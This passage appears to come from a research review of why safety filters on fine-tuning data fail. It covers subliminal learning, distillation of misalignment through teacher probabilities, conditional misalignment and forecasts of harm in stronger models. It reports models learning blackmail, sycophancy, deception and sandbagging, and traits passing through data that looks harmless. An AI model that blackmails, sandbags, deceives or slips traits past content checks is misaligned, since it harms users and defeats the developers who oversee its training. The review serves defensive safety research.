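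The most specific objection concerned bold text. The researchers found it in 29% of the midtrained model's answers, and fine-tuning raised that to 96%. A reader who attempted a quick replication with Claude's help found it in 69% of the midtrained model's answers. From that baseline, fine-tuning would have added 27 points instead of 67, leaving much less for a filter to remove. The reader also found that deleting bold markers from the right examples did help. The reader believed the researchers had edited only the coding data, but the researchers wrote that they edited the training data in general. The reader used different questions and warned that the replication might contain subtle errors, so the size of the gap between the two baselines is uncertain.

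### Replacing answers instead of deleting them

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) compares deleting examples with replacing their answers. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's data. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the fine-tuned model often doubted that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Neither trait carried over when the researchers used the answers from OLMo's own data, which other companies' models had written.

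The researchers then identified the 734 prompts where either set of answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with OLMo's removed the date confusion, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play. A replacement answer teaches the model a different behaviour, whereas deletion leaves it with no direct example to follow, so it may generalise from Gemini's answers to the remaining prompts.

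This agrees with Luo and colleagues' finding that rewriting influential answers worked much better than deleting them. It also means a failed removal test does not prove that a score picked the wrong examples. The prompts that mentioned dates clearly mattered, but a retraining test that only deleted them would not have shown that they did.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that has no visible connection to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and reports a replication on open models.

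Cloud and colleagues prompted one model, the teacher, by telling it that it loves cats, then had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. A filter discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tuned another model, the student, on the remaining sequences, without the prompt about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose cats much more often than before the fine-tuning. They saw misalignment pass from teacher to student in the same way through numbers, code and written reasoning.

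A model that is better at reading the data would probably not solve this problem. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, recount that neither language-model judges nor the other data analyses in the original work could identify the teacher's trait from the numbers it generated. Shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed the effect. The effect also depends on the teacher and student having the same starting weights, which suggests that the numbers don't have a hidden meaning that any model could learn.

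Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the starting weights shared by the teacher and student. Noise should weaken any meaningful association between animals and numbers, but transfer from teacher to student became 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in a Llama model. They conclude that accidental connections inside the network carry much of the signal.

### The gradient argument

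A short calculation explains why the starting weights matter. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's weights after a small change that gives it the trait. Let J be the Jacobian at θ₀, the matrix of how each output on the number prompts changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

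student's step ≈ ηJᵀJΔ

To see whether this step moves the student toward the teacher, take its dot product with Δ:

Δ·(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student either moves partly toward the teacher or, if the two models don't differ on the number prompts, doesn't move at all. Suppose the teacher acquired the trait through a small gradient step, Δ = −εh, where h is the gradient of a loss that is low when the model shows the trait. The student's step then changes that loss by about −(η/ε)‖JΔ‖², so if it moves at all, the student acquires some of the trait too, whatever the prompts are about.

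Suppose a model has two weights and one output, with Δ = (1, 1) and J = (0.3, −0.1). The outputs differ by 0.2, and with η = 1 the student's step is (0.06, −0.02). The second weight moves in the opposite direction from Δ, but the step's dot product with Δ is still positive, at 0.04. If the student has different starting weights, the weight at the same position in the network may have a different function, and then a step that fits the numbers has no general tendency to produce the trait.

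The guarantee covers only the first step and does not give the size of the effect. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains that a student may stop moving toward the trait once the teacher is far from the shared starting point. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, therefore tracked a whole training run in a small network that recognises handwritten digits.

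Kitkana and Arora used a network with ten outputs for the digits and three with no meaning. They trained a teacher on the digits, then trained a student with the same starting weights to match only the teacher's three meaningless outputs, on images of random noise. The student correctly classified 55% of digits on average across 100 seeds, where guessing gives about 10%. The gradients for matching the teacher and for recognising digits were almost unrelated, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the cosine was positive on 78% of steps. This small alignment caused the transfer. When they removed the shared component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the three outputs as well as before.

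### What this means for scorers

A scorer that reads only content gives a list of numbers the same score whichever model will train on it. But a list generated by a teacher model may pass a trait to a student that shares the teacher's starting weights and have no effect on another student, so one score can't be right for both. More accurate labels don't help, because the text is harmless by any definition based on its meaning.

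Gradients from the starting model contain some information about the trait. Hadley and Gultepe gave some teachers a trait by adding a vector to their activations. The average gradient on the numbers these teachers generated correlated with the vector, but the activations on the same numbers did not. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found a weak signal in gradients averaged over 1,024 prompts. A developer who already suspects a particular trait could use an average over the dataset to check for it, but not to find which examples to remove. The gradients also have to come from a model that shares the starting weights, which rules out most small proxies. It would be easier for the developer to check which model wrote the data.

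Subliminal learning is also fragile. Researchers usually train the student with LoRA, an adapter whose rank limits how many independent directions the change to each weight matrix can have. In Nief and colleagues' experiments with a Qwen model, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports the same for Qwen, Llama and OLMo, and no transfer with plain gradient descent even when the student fitted the data well. Results also vary between studies. Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe's Llama 3.1 students chose the teacher's animal almost every time.

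It is therefore uncertain how much subliminal learning affects commercial models. Subliminal learning is also an unlikely cause of the Gemini results, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. Google DeepMind's researchers consider their experiment evidence against it.

### Filtering the student's own answers

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether misalignment can pass from a teacher model to a student model when the student writes the training text. The teacher was a model fine-tuned on harmful answers in one narrow domain, such as medical advice. The student was the same model before that fine-tuning, and it answered 240 harmless prompts on a wide range of subjects.

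The training method, on-policy distillation, uses the teacher only to compute a probability for each token in the student's answer. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher's probability is higher than the student's, and less likely if it is lower.

Training might simply have reinforced the few misaligned answers that the student wrote. To rule this out, Askin and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check each answer before the student trained on it. They kept only answers that scored above 60 out of 100 for both alignment and coherence, which left 80–85% of them. The final test counted an answer as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment, so the filter was stricter than the test. The table shows the share of misaligned answers:

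| Model | Teacher | Student, no filter | Student, filtered answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.1% | 39.3% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 49.8% | 36.8% | 37.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 46.5% | 34.4% | 33.8% |

The filter made almost no difference because it checked only the text, and the harmful influence came from the teacher model's probabilities. A sensible answer about saving money can pass the filter even though the teacher's tendency to recommend gambling affects the probability it assigns to every word in that answer.

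Askin and colleagues also reversed the experiment. They trained misaligned Llama students on the same kind of harmful answers that had misaligned them, this time using the original, well-behaved model's probabilities as the target. The share of misaligned answers fell from 75.3% to 3.3%, even though a content filter would have rejected all of the training text.

These results don't directly measure how well filters work in ordinary fine-tuning, where the student learns only from the text. Askin and colleagues came closer by fine-tuning students on filtered answers from the teacher itself. The students still gave misaligned answers 26–30% of the time, but without a comparison on unfiltered answers, we can't tell how much the filter helped. Some mildly bad advice may also have passed the filter.

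Mathematics answers leave less room for bad advice. On a narrower set of tests, the original Llama model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time. Fine-tuning on filtered mathematics answers from misaligned teachers raised this to 25.6%, and filtered answers on general subjects raised it to 57.6%. The students had the same starting weights as their teachers and were trained with LoRA, the conditions under which subliminal learning is most likely. Researchers would also need to train a student on mathematics answers from the original model to tell how much of the rise came from the teacher.

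### Misalignment that appears only in some contexts

A filter can also seem to work because the test doesn't cover situations where the model still misbehaves. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied three ways of reducing emergent misalignment: diluting the bad data with good data, training on good data afterwards, and changing the training prompts so that the bad behaviour seems acceptable. Each made the models look aligned or nearly aligned on standard questions, but the models gave misaligned answers again when the prompts resembled the training data.

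In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were safe and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, including one from a user who is bored on a road trip. When the researchers changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

The effect was larger with insecure code. The researchers mixed it with ordinary helpful conversations and tested the models with and without an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. With 20% insecure code in the data and this instruction in the prompt, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2% of the time. Without the instruction, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data.

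Training on good data afterwards worked better. A GPT-4o model trained first on only insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of the questions with the Python instruction. This was still about ten times the rate without the instruction.

The third approach, inoculation prompting, adds an explanation of the bad behaviour to the training prompts, to make the model less likely to adopt that behaviour in general. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model then behaved well with no system prompt, but it often gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was a harmless instruction to be truth-seeking or honest. Including written reasoning in the training data, or using answers the model had written itself, generally reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

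An imperfect filter leaves a diluted dataset much like the one Dubiński and colleagues studied, though they did not test filters. In Rosser and Lee's test with planted advice, filtering with the probe left 1,417 risky examples, about 24% of the remaining data, and filtering with the judge left 163, or 2.7%. The misalignment rates of 2.7% and 0% came from eight standard questions, so the models might behave worse in conversations about investments. Dubiński and colleagues still found conditional misalignment when insecure code made up 5% of the data, but it is unknown whether 2.7% risky advice would be enough.

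Developers can look for this problem by writing test prompts that share the subject, format and system prompt of the examples they removed. Subliminal traits can also depend on context. When Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and in 12.9% with an empty one. In that case developers would have no removed examples to base their test prompts on, because the numbers would contain nothing for a content filter to flag.

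## Forecasting misalignment in stronger models

A filter judges examples one at a time, but a developer may only need to know whether a dataset as a whole is safe to train on. Results from weaker models trained on the same data could help answer that. Small models can often predict which pretraining data will give a larger model more ability, but harm is less well studied. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested whether anyone can predict the harm from fine-tuning data for models stronger than those already observed. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who built Anthropic's weapons filter.)

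### The benchmark

Their benchmark has more than 5,000 questions, covering 17 target models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes. Each question asks whether fine-tuning one model on one dataset will make one failure more common. The failures include sycophancy, deception and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability).

Ten of the datasets each teach one failure in one field, such as finance answers that hide uncertainty. GPT-4o wrote the answers, and GPT-5 kept only those that contained the failure but would probably get past a safety reviewer. Six datasets contain only sound factual answers. The other 16 come from Dolci and UltraChat, two ordinary fine-tuning collections. Some of these 16 are clean, and the rest have up to 50% faulty examples mixed in.

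The researchers measured each failure with 200 multiple-choice questions. In one question, a user wants to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and the misaligned option is the only one of four that praises the idea. Each model answered every question 20 times, and its score is the share of times it picked the misaligned option.

A failure counts as having emerged if it meets two conditions. The increase must be statistically significant across the 200 questions (p < 0.05 in a paired test), and it must exceed a threshold:

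threshold = μ + Kσ

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes when the same model trains on the six sound datasets. The researchers chose K for each model so that at most 5% of harmless training runs would cross the threshold. If harmless training raises a model's sycophancy score by 0.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and K is 2, an increase must exceed 1.3 points to count as a failure. Without this condition, an increase of 0.5 points could count. Even with it, about 15% of the failures that emerged after training on faulty data were increases of less than one point.

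The researchers held out the five most capable models for testing: Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.6-27B, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Super 120B, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. They also held out nine datasets, so every test case combined a new model with new data. They ranked the models by a general capability index rather than size, so the test group includes a 9-billion-parameter model but not a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The test group scores about 24 to 37 on the index and the others 9 to 23, so the experiment covers a modest step up in capability. All five test models were weaker than the frontier models that made the forecasts.

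### Asking a model and showing it weaker models' results

The simplest forecaster is a frontier model that reads 100 training examples and a description of the target, then gives a probability. The table compares the forecasters by AUC, which here is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a failure that emerged than to one that did not.

| Forecaster | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Target model, asked about itself | 0.448 |
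| Frontier models, asked directly | 0.48–0.65 |
| Open model fine-tuned on past results | 0.682 |
| How common each failure is, and nothing else | 0.713 |
| Frontier models shown weaker models' results | 0.72–0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol given four signals | 0.785 |
| Logistic regression on the same four signals | 0.801 |

The fifth row bears most directly on transfer from small models. There, the forecaster's input included how often each weaker model chose the misaligned option before and after training on the same dataset. This raised the AUC of three frontier models from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. Most of the improvement came from the first weaker model, so a single inexpensive training run can considerably improve on a frontier model's unaided forecast. Results from more than about seven weaker models did not help further.

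But part of that gain may have nothing to do with the dataset. Some failures emerge far more often than others, and a table of weaker models' results shows which ones. Knowing only how common each failure is gives an AUC of 0.713. Measuring how much of the gain is specific to the dataset would require comparing forecasts for the same failure across datasets, and the researchers report that comparison only for other forecasters.

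The regression learned from 2,336 past outcomes, whereas the frontier models interpreted the table without any training on the task. The regression's lead over the weak-model forecaster therefore doesn't show that reading the data is more informative than training weak models on it. A fairer test would add the weaker models' results to the regression as a fifth signal, which Chen and colleagues do not report doing.

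### When weak models give no warning

A developer can't use a weak model to detect data that only affects strong ones. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters on insecure code and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, became more misaligned in both training runs, while three other models did in one. With GPT-4o included, the correlation between model size and the effect was 0.67. A developer who tested this data on an 8-billion-parameter model would probably have concluded that it was safe.

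*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found no clear relation between size and misalignment among eight open models trained on 13 datasets. A 14-billion-parameter Ministral model changed the most, and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model hardly changed. This is compatible with Schreiber and Goldstein's results, because they saw a consistent effect only above 200 billion parameters and the largest of these eight models had 70 billion. The kind of data matters too. Insecure code produced almost no misaligned answers to the usual test questions in the eight models, but bad advice misaligned models as small as 1 billion parameters in experiments by Paulo and colleagues. Even so, Schreiber and Goldstein found a stronger correlation with size, 0.90, when they trained on medical data.

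The length of training also matters. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure coding task after 8 of 40 steps but was not measurably more misaligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. Its alignment then fell sharply. A proxy trained for too few steps could therefore miss the harm, so a forecast applies to a dataset and a training procedure together.

### The four signals

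The best forecaster in the benchmark combines four numbers, all available before the target model is trained:

- **Failure frequency (α)** is how often this failure emerged in earlier training runs.
- **Coherence (γ)** is a grade from 0 to 100 for how consistently and deliberately the data pushes a model toward this failure. GPT-5 samples 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples and writes a short report, and Gemini 2.5 Pro grades the data from the report and a few examples. The grade is an average of five readings.
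- **Breadth (B)** is the dataset's highest coherence grade for any of the 16 failures. It stands for a general push toward bad behaviour, and it correlated at 0.79 with the number of failures that emerged.
- **Prior tendency (b)** is how often the target model already chooses the misaligned option.

Logistic regression converts a weighted sum of these into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), with

z = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b

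Each signal is measured in standard deviations from its average. If all four are average, z is −1.97 and the forecast is 12%. Raising γ and B by one standard deviation gives 48%, and raising α as well gives 71%.

B is the maximum of the γ grades and correlates with γ at 0.97, so the regression can't reliably separate their effects. The minus sign on γ is therefore weak evidence that data is safer when it pushes harder toward the failure. Leaving out either variable slightly improved the AUC. Without both, the forecaster ignored the data entirely, and the AUC fell from 0.797 to 0.736 (these figures come from a version fitted to slightly less data).

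Reading the data helps more when a developer is comparing datasets. Within a single failure mode, failure frequency has an AUC of 0.5 because it gives every dataset the same forecast. Adding the target's prior tendency raises the AUC to 0.70, and adding the two content grades raises it to 0.79.

On a test set with equal numbers of failures that did and did not emerge, the regression was right 69.7% of the time, compared with 48.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol when asked directly. The regression also gave better probabilities, as measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the failure emerged, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Only 22% of the failures scored this way emerged, so forecasting 22% every time would score about 0.17. The regression scored 0.134. Given the same four signals, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the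 regression did, but its score of 0.206 was worse than the constant forecast's.

All 426 test cases come from 27 fine-tuning runs, so the AUC of 0.801 is less certain than it would be with 426 independent cases. Across 200 random splits of the models and datasets, the AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

The method also captures little of what makes a stronger model different. Three of the four signals are the same for every target, and the fourth has a small weight, so the regression mainly estimates how hazardous a dataset is for models in general. In the training results, up to 40% of the variation came from how particular models responded to particular datasets, though this figure includes noise.

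The method also needs much more compute than the small proxy models used to filter pretraining data. Two large models process the data, and one of them grades it five times for each of 16 failures. This is practical for 1,000 examples, especially as the developer can reuse the grades for any number of target models, but not for sorting a web corpus.

A forecaster that reads content should also miss subliminal traits. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead averages the target model's own activations over the dataset and adds the result to its activations while it answers test questions. This took about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning, but it requires access to the model's weights. For harmless-looking data that favours pandas, the method predicted that Qwen3-14B would name pandas 25.8% of the time, and the trained model did so 30% of the time. The method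 was worse at ranking datasets by safety. It correctly predicted that each of four datasets would make Qwen3-14B less safe, but it predicted the least damage from the two code datasets, which did the most. The real differences were only a few points, so chance may explain some of this.

### Filtering UltraChat

Chen and colleagues next used the forecasts to clean data. Their filter forecasts the risk of each failure and gives the forecast and its reasoning to a language model, which removes examples that show the predicted behaviour. The filter repeats this until no forecast exceeds its harmless baseline.

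They first checked label accuracy on a mix of sound answers, sycophantic business advice and sandbagged coding help. The forecasts raised the classifier's F1 from 0.66 to 0.75. Recall on the sandbagging examples rose from 2% to 21%, so the classifier still missed most of them.

They then filtered 1,000 UltraChat conversations that had already passed OpenAI's moderation filter, and fine-tuned several models on the result. The forecast-based filter removed 244 conversations. The table shows the average increase in misaligned choices across 15 failures, in percentage points:

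| Target model | No filter | Forecast-based filter | 244 removed at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.02 or less | 0.02 or less | 0.02 or less |

The filter reduced misalignment in the first three models, but removing random conversations worked better for GPT-4.1. Only the reduction for Qwen3.5-4B was well above half a point, a change the researchers consider too small to matter. Random removal doubled that model's misalignment, which suggests that results vary considerably between training runs.

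Clean UltraChat may contain too little harmful material for a filter to matter. When the researchers replaced 10% of it with sycophantic advice, the forecast-based filter reduced the added misalignment by 26% in Qwen3.5-4B and 59% in Nemotron.

### Multiple-choice and open-ended results

The researchers also tested the GPT-4.1 versions with Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing behaviour in open-ended conversations. GPT-5.5 talked to each version for up to 30 turns, in 1,500 conversations, and graded how concerning its behaviour was from 1 to 10. GPT-4.1 averaged 2.82 before fine-tuning. Training on unfiltered UltraChat raised this by 0.13 and training on the filtered version raised it by 0.09, a difference indistinguishable from zero. In audits of up to 10 turns, the increase was larger with the filter (0.31) than without it (0.26), though those audits covered the versions unevenly.

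This is weak evidence that the multiple-choice test was wrong. The filter reduced GPT-4.1's misaligned choices by only 0.11 points, and an effect that small would be hard to see in any conversation. But the multiple-choice test favours the filter, because the forecaster learned from outcomes measured with the same kind of question. An audit of the models trained with added sycophancy would be more informative, since the filter made a larger difference in those models.

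There is good reason to expect the two kinds of test to disagree. A multiple-choice question includes the flattering answer, so the model only has to pick it, whereas in conversation the model has to produce the flattery itself, perhaps after many turns of pressure. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that an agent's good answers about a described situation need not mean it will behave well in a real one. In OpenAI's experiment, too, multiple-choice questions showed differences between models that most chat and agent tests did not show.

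In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested the effect of format by giving models the same questions with and without answer options. Without options, models scored 19.6 points better on sycophancy and 4.8 points better on social bias. Part of the gap may come from scoring, because a language model graded the open answers. The gap wouldn't affect a ranking of datasets if it were the same after training on each of them. The ranking changes when one dataset mainly affects which option a model picks and another mainly affects what it writes.

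The choice of behaviours can reverse a ranking in the same way. Domingues and colleagues tested every fine-tuned model on both the eight open-ended questions common in studies of emergent misalignment and 3,202 items covering eight specific behaviours, including deception and discrimination. For each behaviour, they divided the increase in its rate by the largest increase possible, so a rise from 10% to 40% counts as 0.33.

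On the eight questions, models trained on wrong financial advice gave misaligned answers 18% of the time, compared with 17% for sycophantic data and 8% for data containing hallucinations. On the longer test of specific behaviours, the average change was 0.33 for the sycophantic data and 0.31 for the data containing hallucinations, each more than twice the change for financial advice. A developer would therefore discard the financial advice first if they relied on the eight questions, but last if they used the longer test.

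The two measures ranked 21% of all dataset pairs in opposite orders, although they agreed well about the size of the larger effects. Both were applied to the same models from the same training runs, so poor transfer can't be the cause. In Magnusson and colleagues' study, small models ranked about 20% of pairs differently from larger ones, so changing the measure can reverse about as many comparisons as changing the model size did in that study. A developer who tests small models with multiple-choice questions and the large model with conversations could therefore see many reversals even if the data affects both models in the same way. To find out whether harm transfers, the developer would need to give both models the same test, one that measures the behaviour that matters in use.
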